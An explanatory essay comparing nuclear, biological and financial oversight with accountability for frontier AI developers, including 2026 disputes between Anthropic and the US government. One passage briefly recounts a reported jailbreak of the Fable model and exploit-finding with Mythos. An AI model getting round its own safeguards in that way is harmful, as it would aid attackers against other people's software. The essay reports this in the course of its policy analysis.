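# Democratic accountability for privately controlled dual-use technologies: what nuclear, biological and financial regulation offer for advanced AI

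## What accountability means, and why private control makes it difficult

The problem of democratic accountability for privately controlled dual-use technologies is how to make companies answer to the public for technology that can harm people who never chose to deal with them. A dual-use technology has valuable civilian uses but can also cause mass harm or have military uses. Nuclear power is the classic example, and research on dangerous microbes is another. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem because private firms lead the field. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

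Customers and shareholders can discipline a company by leaving it, but a family living downwind of a reactor has no contract to cancel. Over roughly a century, democracies have tried other ways to hold such companies accountable, from public ownership to lawsuits, and some have worked much better than others. Although financial products are not weapons, finance belongs in the comparison because a failing bank can ruin people who never banked there, and because governments have built some of their most elaborate systems for supervising private firms around banks and stock markets.

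### Actor, forum and consequence

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor must account for what it did and give its reasons, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may then face consequences. People often use the word to praise any institution they think is well run, but Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given arrangement counts.

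For a nationally chartered American bank, the bank is the actor and its main forum is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that charters and supervises such banks. The bank starts its explanation by filing quarterly figures on its loans, capital and losses. Examiners can then ask why it still carries a doubtful loan at full value. They judge the soundness of the bank as a whole, and if their judgement is unfavourable, the agency can fine the bank, order it to change its practices or remove its officers.

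A company that runs an American power reactor is accountable in the same way to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. The company must report certain shutdowns and equipment failures, along with their causes. Inspectors can ask why a pump failed the same test twice. The commission decides whether the company broke the terms of its licence and how seriously, and it can fine the company or keep the reactor shut.

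Scholars have disagreed about whether the last element, the possibility of a sanction, belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. A bank that goes thirty years without a fine is still accountable if the agency could have fined it. The forum also need not impose the sanction itself. An audit office can expose waste without any power to stop it, and parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. By the same logic, an outside tester who cannot block the release of an AI model can still be part of an accountability relation if a regulator or court is ready to act on the findings, but otherwise only supplies information.

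Several practices that are mistaken for accountability do not meet this definition. Transparency is not enough because a company can publish a safety report without any particular body having the job of questioning it. Bovens treats openness only as a precondition for accountability. Public consultation gathers opinions before a decision but does not provide for judgement or consequences afterwards. Control is a broader category than accountability, since a government can direct a firm through orders or subsidies without asking it to justify what it did. An export ban, for example, controls the exporter but does not by itself hold it to account.

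Bovens also describes the problem of many hands. In any large organisation, so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who is responsible. A forum can hold the organisation itself answerable, or its chief, or every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Courts and agencies often choose the organisation because they then don't have to establish who did what. As a result, the people who made the decision may never have to explain it.

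### Where a private company stands

Bovens wrote about public bodies, and his account of *democratic* accountability depends on their being public. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to officials. Officials then explain their actions to ministers, ministers to representatives, and representatives to voters. His democratic test of an accountability arrangement is how far it lets elected bodies monitor and evaluate what officials do, and induce them to change it.

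A private company has no place in this chain. Its directors get their power from shareholders, so voters, who never delegated that power, cannot withdraw it. A legislature that wants the company to answer to citizens has to build the connection by law, usually by making the company answer to an agency that in turn answers to the legislature and the courts. Either step can fail. The company may account fully to an agency that no elected body can correct, or the agency may drift towards serving the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture.

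The company also knows more than the agency that oversees it. It built the product and employs the people who understand it, and much of what the agency learns comes from the company's own reports. Commercial success adds to the company's bargaining power. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, gives an example from encryption. Until the 1970s the US government was practically the only user of encryption products in the country. Academics then invented a form of cryptography suited to commercial computing, and banks, shops and hospitals came to need it. The government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The restrictions hurt American software firms, while determined foreign users obtained strong encryption anyway. After free-speech lawsuits and new legislation, the government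 dismantled most of the controls within a few years of 1996. It had a real security interest throughout, but it had lost the agreement of the companies and researchers whose cooperation it needed.

### Safety is a different question

Technical safety and democratic accountability are separate properties, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. An expert crew could run a reactor for forty years without an accident and refuse to answer any questions from outsiders. A legislature can also knowingly approve a dangerous project after a full public debate.

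In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, the political scientist Robert Dahl asks why anyone should object to rule by experts if the experts are good. He summarized the book's argument in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture given in Chile. Guardianship is Plato's idea that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Dahl grants that nuclear weapons policy is about the best case for it, since few subjects are as complex and none has larger consequences. He lists reactor safety and the regulation of DNA research among the other issues of exceptional technical difficulty facing modern states.

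His first reply is that the central decisions are moral as well as technical. A weapons designer has no special authority on whether a country may threaten a massacre to prevent one, which targets it may aim at or when it should surrender. His second reply is that experts can misjudge questions within their own field. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did. By the time of the lecture, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. Dahl also cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A disease will kill 600 people; one programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the first. When the experimenters described the same options in different words,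 most chose the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as readily as naive ones.

These examples show that experts err, but they are weaker evidence that voters or legislators would err less often. Only in the missile case did outsiders foresee more than the planners did. The stronger part of the argument distinguishes delegating authority from alienating it. Citizens who delegate a decision to specialists can take it back, but under guardianship they have given it up for good, and Dahl notes that revolution is their only remedy. He does not object to expertise itself, but he wants technocrats to be governed rather than to rule.

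Dahl had worried about this for decades. In a 1953 essay recalled by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), he called it a plain fact that democratic politics did not work effectively on atomic energy policy. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Sterre van Buuren distinguishes obstacles to democratic control that come from the weapons themselves from those that result from government choices about them. She counts far-reaching secrecy and the concentration of power in one leader among the choices, because different assumptions about strategy would allow alternatives. But no government can choose to remove the speed and destructiveness of a nuclear war, and no national democracy can give a vote to the foreigners its weapons would kill. The second limit applies to some degree to every technology whose accidents cross borders.

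### What the law means by dual use

Legal definitions of dual use vary with the purpose of the law. The European Union's 2021 export-control regulation covers goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. American export rules distinguish commercial uses from military or weapons-proliferation uses. US policy on biological research has used a different concept, "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone, whether military or civilian, could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops or national security.

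The definition of dual use determines which firms and laboratories owe any duties, and researchers disagree about it. Vermeer counts nuclear technology, the internet and encryption as dual use but leaves out genetic engineering, by which he means joining DNA from different organisms and editing human embryos. He treats synthetic biology and biological weapons separately. Under a definition that includes mass harm, much modern genetic work would count as dual use.

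### Three histories in brief

Nuclear technology in the United States began as a state monopoly, which Congress wrote into law in 1946. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace initiative of 1953 shifted policy towards promoting civilian uses, and a new act in 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence. For two decades one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress then broke the agency up, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in 1975. Abroad, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promoted peaceful uses and came to inspect civilian nuclear material. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 each led to reforms.

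In biology, the first restraint came from scientists. When researchers in the early 1970s learned to combine DNA from different organisms, many halted their experiments until they understood the hazards, and participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on terms for resuming. The following year the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. Laboratories that took no federal money could choose whether to follow them. Self-restraint has been less reliable in gene editing. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos. His work breached his country's regulations, and Vermeer points out that other researchers had known about it and had not stopped it.

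Finance went the other way, from private markets to public rules, and most of the important rules were responses to losses. After the crash of 1929 and the bank failures that followed, Congress created federal deposit insurance, required companies that sell securities to disclose their finances, and in 1934 set up the Securities and Exchange Commission to police the markets. Congress left much of the daily discipline of brokers to industry bodies supervised by the commission. Accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

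### How AI differs

The American government owned the nuclear material and the secrets before any company had a reactor. In AI, private firms hold the models and employ much of the expertise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists the dominant role of private industry among the differences that researchers consistently raise, along with the speed of progress, the difficulty of monitoring software and the lack of global consensus on the risks.

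The product is also easy to copy. Training a model produces a computer file of weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the model behaves. Stealing uranium reduces the owner's stock, but a thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place, and nobody can recall the copies. Governments can try to track the specialised chips on which companies train large models, as they track uranium, but Hatz cites work showing that this comparison is limited, because chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

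A permit tied to a site or a purpose suits a power reactor, which has one main job and stays in one place. It fits an AI model badly, because the same model may tutor a child and help an intruder look for a weakness in a bank's software. A model's capabilities can also change within months, through further training or new tools attached to it, whereas a reactor design stays in service for decades. A safety assessment of a model can therefore be out of date before an agency has finished reviewing it.

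The most fundamental difference may be in testing. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from records of thousands of pumps. AI developers can report how a model behaved in the tests they ran, but there is no agreed method for turning those results into a probability of disaster. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews want AI companies to prove in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as modern nuclear regulation requires of operators. This demand is sensible only to the extent that someone can measure the risk. Other researchers in her review say that nuclear methods are hard to apply to AI because the models are opaque and it is unclear what "safe" would mean.

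Van Buuren's distinction is useful here too. The technology itself allows a file to be copied, but outsiders know little about how a company trained and tested its model mostly because the company has chosen not to tell them, and a law could change that.

### What analogies are worth

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw explicitly on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. They cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation are the newest, and she finds them quite optimistic about adapting proven frameworks. She mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where nuclear institutions are a poor template, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals thinkable and shows mistakes to avoid. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of the 1940s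 for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to at least one of the works, rivals can be expected to see a similar AI proposal the same way. Her selection rules favour her conclusion somewhat, because she left out works that made no recommendation for AI or engaged too little with a nuclear case. Writers who thought the whole comparison was useless were therefore less likely to be included, although she does discuss such critics.

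Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none is a wholly suitable model for governing AI. If AI turns out to be very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor, he considers nuclear governance the most useful model. If it poses little risk, he thinks the loose, privately led governance of the internet would be enough. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the norms and partnerships used for genetic engineering to the aggressive controls that failed for encryption.

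People may choose an analogy to suit a conclusion they already hold. Vermeer's introduction gives some reason to suspect this. He picked his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing their governance models for AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the IAEA, a group of open-source advocates wanted openness and broad access, and others wanted a moratorium like the one on DNA experiments. To address this, Vermeer matches each model to the characteristics of the technology. This helps, but the camps disagree about the most important characteristic, which is how dangerous AI is. It is safer to compare single mechanisms, such as a licence or an audit, and to count their failures as well as their successes. An inspection regime could then prove useful for AI even if AI has almost nothing else in common with a nuclear reactor.

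Four transfer questions test whether a mechanism from another field could work for AI.

1. **Can the overseer observe what it controls?** Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count material. An AI inspector would need access to models, test results and computing records, most of which sit on a company's own systems.

2. **Can it order a change and enforce the order?** Researchers who propose an IAEA for AI have to reckon with that agency's own troubles with enforcement. For AI, timing matters as well, since an order that arrives after the weights have leaked may achieve very little.

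3. **Is it independent of the firm yet expert enough to judge it?** The two requirements pull against each other when most of the people who understand a technology work for the companies that sell it.

4. **Can citizens or their representatives see and correct the overseer?** In the 1970s the National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications for the US government, warned an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break arms-export rules. The press reported it and Congress held hearings, after which the agency began to discuss its concerns in public and, for a time, reached an agreement with academics on the limits of its review. It could be corrected because outsiders had found out what it was doing.

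## Public ownership and emergency orders

A government controls a dangerous technology most directly when it owns the technology or can legally take over the company that does. The United States tried ownership with nuclear energy, and it routinely takes over failing banks. In 2026 it also issued emergency orders against an AI developer, under laws that Congress had written for other problems.

### The nuclear monopoly

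In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress gave the civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, including plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the commission judged capable of releasing large amounts of energy in a chain reaction. Existing owners lost their title and received compensation. The commission also became the sole owner of the plants that made such material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could still own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it had left the ground.

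The commission could lend material to hospitals and laboratories in amounts too small to make a weapon. It had to recall the material from anyone who ignored its safety rules or used it for a purpose they had not disclosed. The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent and decided each year how much material to produce. The president also made the final decision if the armed forces persisted in objecting to a commission decision. The monopoly therefore kept private parties from stockpiling bomb material and gave an elected official final authority over it.

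The act let the commission hire contractors to run its state-owned plants, provided that they reported to it and accepted frequent inspection. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran the main production sites. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) offers a reason why governments so often rely on such arrangements. A state that relies on private experts gets better technology but less control, and when it tightens control it loses some of the expertise. The paper traces how the United States kept changing its approach to autonomous weapons because no arrangement gave it enough expertise and enough control. The early nuclear programme fits this pattern, although a study of one country and one kind of weapon is limited evidence for a general law.

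Congress ended the government's monopoly in two steps. The 1954 act opened reactors to private companies, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel too. President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called this the most significant change to atomic energy law since 1954. After a transition, private ownership of power-reactor fuel became mandatory in 1973, according to a history in an online archive kept by the advocacy organisation ICAAD.

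A note to the 1964 law, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the US Code, provides that private ownership of the fuel did not affect the government's powers to control and regulate it. The commission still decided who could hold fuel and on what terms, and its inspectors could still check the amounts. A government could likewise control an AI model without owning the weights.

### What secrecy cost

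The 1946 act also restricted information. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, it was the first US statute to set up a programme for doing so, and only its 1954 successor has done the same since. Under ordinary classification, an official decides that a government document should be secret. The act's new category, Restricted Data, covered information about atomic weapons and the production and use of fissionable material from the moment it existed, whoever had produced it. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret". In principle, a private citizen working from library books could produce information that it was a crime to pass on.

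*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a historical essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, describes how officials used the system against critics. Scientists who had lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy became targets of the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and their lawyers often could not see information relevant to their cases. Secrecy also strained relations with Britain and obstructed legitimate research and investment, but it did not keep out Soviet spies, and the Soviet Union soon had its own bombs. The essay suggests that excessive secrecy may have sped up the arms race, but this is harder to establish because the Soviet government had strong reasons to build a bomb anyway.

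The harm to public debate is easier to see. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers recommended, in a secret report, against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman decided the matter three months later, after a small circle of officials and scientists had argued over it. Most voters learned there had been a choice only when he announced his decision.

Thirty years later, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, tested the secrecy rules when it planned to print an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said that he had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews, and that he wanted to show how secrecy kept citizens from debating weapons policy. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government asked a federal court to block publication, arguing that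 the article contained Restricted Data regardless of where Morland had found the information.

Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to a bomb, but he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could help another country build one, and that nobody could undo such a mistake. The court kept much of the argument under seal, so the public could not judge the government's evidence. While the magazine appealed, a researcher found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer and amateur student of weapons. The government dropped the case the next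 day, and the magazine published the article.

No higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. The injunction worked for six months against a publisher who obeyed it, but became pointless when someone else printed the information.

### Taking over a bank

Bank regulators can take over a privately owned bank in an evening, and they have done it hundreds of times since 2008. The authority that chartered the bank declares that it has failed and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, as receiver. The chartering authority is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for national banks and usually a state banking department for others.

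A 1991 US law limits how long regulators can delay acting on a failing bank. In the 1980s, regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Under the law, when a bank's tangible equity (roughly, what its owners would have left after it paid its debts) falls to 2 per cent of its assets, the regulator generally has ninety days to close it or justify another course in writing.

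Before regulators close a failing bank, FDIC staff usually examine its books and quietly invite healthy banks to bid. Regulators tend to close the bank on a Friday evening, and the FDIC, as receiver, then takes over all the powers of its shareholders, directors and officers. It can sell the deposits and branches to the winning bidder, cancel burdensome contracts, and hold most suppliers to theirs even if a clause would let them leave when the bank fails. If there is no buyer, it can run a temporary "bridge bank" until it finds one. The branches often reopen on Monday with the same tellers and a new name.

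When a bank fails, shareholders bear the first losses, followed by bondholders and other creditors, and then uninsured depositors. The insurance fund, which banks pay for, protects the remaining depositors. Except in emergencies, the FDIC must handle the failure in the way that costs the fund least. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. California closed the bank the next morning, before the FDIC had found a buyer. That Sunday the government protected even the uninsured depositors, who held most of the money, while the shareholders lost their investment. Many people disliked the rescue, but the law allowed it only with two-thirds votes of both the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards and the agreement of the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president.

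Officials can use this power because legislators settled most of the difficult questions before any bank was in trouble. The receiver has its own money and trained staff, and it can sell the failed bank's business because other banks know how to run branches and value loans. Owners can usually contest a closure only afterwards. Congress added a faster check for the largest financial companies in 2010. If such a company resists a takeover, the Treasury secretary must go to a federal court, which has twenty-four hours to decide whether key findings behind the seizure are arbitrary. No administration has used the 2010 power, so nobody knows how much a judge could examine in a day.

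### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models it had just released. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Anthropic had restricted it to selected partners. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with extra safeguards for general use. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country.

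Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos for all users because it could not check their nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the US order as unprecedented.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. The company said the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and repair the flaws, a task other public models could also do. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning had come from Amazon. ITPro's account of Amazon's work sounds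 more serious because it includes producing exploits, which are working attacks on the flaws. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also builds competing models, so it could have had reason either to understate the danger or to exaggerate it. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders had no good way to judge between the accounts.

In late June the department relaxed the order to let some American organisations use Mythos again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing press reports, puts the number at about 100. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had by then added filters to block the technique in most cases, and it promised the government wider early access to models with national security implications. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that his department had worked with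 the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. In effect the government had granted a licence, although there was no published standard for what a model had to do to get one.

The episode is good evidence that the government can stop a model quickly. The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled or rented. The same order would have achieved far less against a model whose weights anyone could download.

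This case is a weaker example of accountability. Anthropic had to answer to the department, but the department did not have to give the public its reasons, and the affected customers had no hearing. A lawsuit might not have helped much, because the main export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of agencies. Gold also reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

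The case for acting first and explaining later is serious, because if Fable's safeguards had failed, holding hearings first would have given attackers weeks of access. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a fair and transparent process set by statute. A company can easily praise an ideal process while objecting to an actual order, so what it supports when Congress drafts a bill is a better test of its position. Bank closure suggests that the government can act quickly under rules written before an emergency.

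### Who decides on military use

Anthropic's other dispute with the government concerned what the armed forces could do with its Claude models. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

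The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. The company could still sell to other customers. It had to challenge the designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

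In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. One of the laws defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that openly enforcing contract terms did not qualify. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The military could still stop buying Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained, but it could not turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company.

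The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated how the product worked by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to a Formosa Deportiva news report.

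Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it claimed that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the petition had become public by early December 2026, and the designation that the panel upheld remained in force.

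The Pentagon has a democratic argument as well as a military one. Voters elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic's directors, who could change the company's limits at any time. Johansen and Kruck similarly warn that leaving military innovation to uncontrolled private experts runs counter to democratic accountability for the use of force. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, made the practical argument on television in November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a product they may not use for that work is a risk to the supply chain.

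This argument supports the department's right to choose another supplier much better than it supports the designation. Anthropic argues in its petition that, under the panel's reading, a law against hostile foreign actors presumptively applies to every government contractor. The department also kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. That seems inconsistent with a finding of urgent risk, although the department could reply that the problem was its dependence on a supplier with a veto.

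Neither Anthropic's limits nor the department's demand came from a vote in Congress. A statute on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by AI would have more democratic legitimacy than a company's terms of use or a secretary's order. Until there is one, the courts are the main check, and their record on claims of emergency is mixed. That same autumn, the D.C. Circuit stood by its decision to strike down an emergency order that had kept a coal-fired power station open (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*).

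### From compulsion to nationalisation

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives the government more control over a company than an ordinary contract does, but less than a takeover would. The president can use it to make companies accept government orders and fill them before others, and to demand information about an industry. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2023 President Biden used the information power to require reports on the training and safety testing of the largest AI models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to make his company drop its two limits. The act plainly covers goods that a company already sells, but it is unclear whether it could force a developer to retrain a model.

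The Defense Production Act does not let the president take over a company. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that lapse in 1953. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. An American president who wanted to nationalise an AI developer against its will would therefore almost certainly need a new law.

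In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that no start-up could protect such a technology from foreign spies, and that it belonged under a tested chain of command. He imagined something closer to a joint venture with the existing companies than an outright purchase. His argument about spies is plausible, though the Soviet Union stole secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its military guards. His argument about command is less reassuring to anyone who worries about how a president might use the technology. Public ownership moves power from company directors to the executive branch, which may then tell voters very little, as it did in the early nuclear years.

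Britain nationalised Northern Rock, a failing mortgage bank, with more public scrutiny. In February 2008 Parliament took three days to pass a law that let the government take over the bank. An independent valuer, using assumptions set by the law, later decided that the shares had been worth nothing, and the shareholders lost their court challenges.

An AI developer would be harder to take over than either kind of bank. A receiver steps in when a bank's money has run out, so the shareholders usually have little left to lose, but a dangerous AI developer might be thriving. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. The law would also need a trigger based on danger instead of capital, and no one has agreed on a measure of danger as definite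 as the 2 per cent rule.

The receiver would have to secure every copy of the weights before anyone could leave with one. It would also need the training code, the passwords, the records of past tests and the researchers, who are free to resign. It would have to keep the filters and monitoring running, because a model that kept serving customers without them could be more dangerous than it was before the receiver took over.

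A receiver would also need computers to run the model, and many of those belong to other companies. Anthropic has disclosed commitments of about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. They include up to $120.5 billion for capacity from a subsidiary of SpaceX, which also owns a competing model. From early 2027, either side can cancel those agreements with ninety days' notice. A receiver without the FDIC's power over contracts could therefore control a model but have nowhere to run it. If it tried to sell the business, most buyers with enough money and expertise would be rival developers, and the sale would leave fewer companies in control of the technology.

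A narrower power would be easier to use. An official could take charge of one model for a limited time, stop its training or release, guard the weights and leave the rest of the company alone. Since 2010 US law has required the largest banks to file "living wills", which are plans for winding them down in an orderly way if they fail. A similar plan for an AI developer could record who holds the keys to the weights, how to halt a training run and which suppliers must keep working, so that the official would not have to find this out during the emergency.

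## Licensing, and deciding who needs a licence

A company that needs a licence may not start a dangerous activity until an official has examined and approved its plans, whereas an emergency order comes after officials have become alarmed. The law therefore has to define who must apply. Requiring too many companies to apply takes up officials' time with harmless ones, but a dangerous company may escape review if the law covers too few.

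### Drawing the line

Nuclear law starts from physical quantities. Almost anyone in the United States who holds plutonium or enriched uranium needs a licence, and the duties grow with the amount. The strictest security rules begin at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 2 kilograms of plutonium. Such a threshold works because every bomb design needs a minimum amount of material, and inspectors can weigh what is there. But it addresses only the danger of a bomb, so regulators need separate rules for other radioactive sources. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and the caesium inside, which is not fissile, killed four people.

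Banking law uses size to decide which banks face stricter rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied them to bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat groups above $100 billion. Supporters said regional banks were paying to comply with rules meant for much larger banks. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold, three months before the government had to rescue its depositors. Its size had been a poor guide to how fast they could withdraw their money. A Federal Reserve review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that the looser rules had weakened supervision.

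The Dodd-Frank Act also let regulators designate companies case by case. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators under the Treasury secretary, can put a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. This can cover risks that a general threshold would miss, but the council has to defend each choice. It designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, and MetLife sued. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation because the council had departed from its own published guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, and had refused to consider what the designation would cost the company. The government later dropped its appeal. By October 2018 the council had released the other three companies it had designated, leaving none designated.

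AI laws have mostly followed the size model, using training compute instead of assets. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, so its training compute was roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

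In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains why lawmakers settled on compute thresholds. Regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those only after training, or even after release. Before a training run starts, they know roughly how much computing it will use, and only a handful of companies can afford the largest runs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the American policy institute CSIS, compares the thresholds that legislators have chosen. Anthropic (2026) proposed its own in the Advanced AI Framework.

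| Law or proposal | Test for the main duties |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations; officials can also designate smaller models |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Michigan's H.B. 4668, a bill | More than $5 million of computing on the model, and $100 million on all models over 12 months |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

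According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Mythos, the model that alarmed the government that spring, was not among the three. Outsiders may simply have had no good estimate for it, but that is itself a problem if a threshold depends on a figure only the company knows.

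Better training methods can also make a dangerous capability achievable with fewer operations than any fixed threshold. Michigan's low figure of $5 million seems meant to cover DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security".

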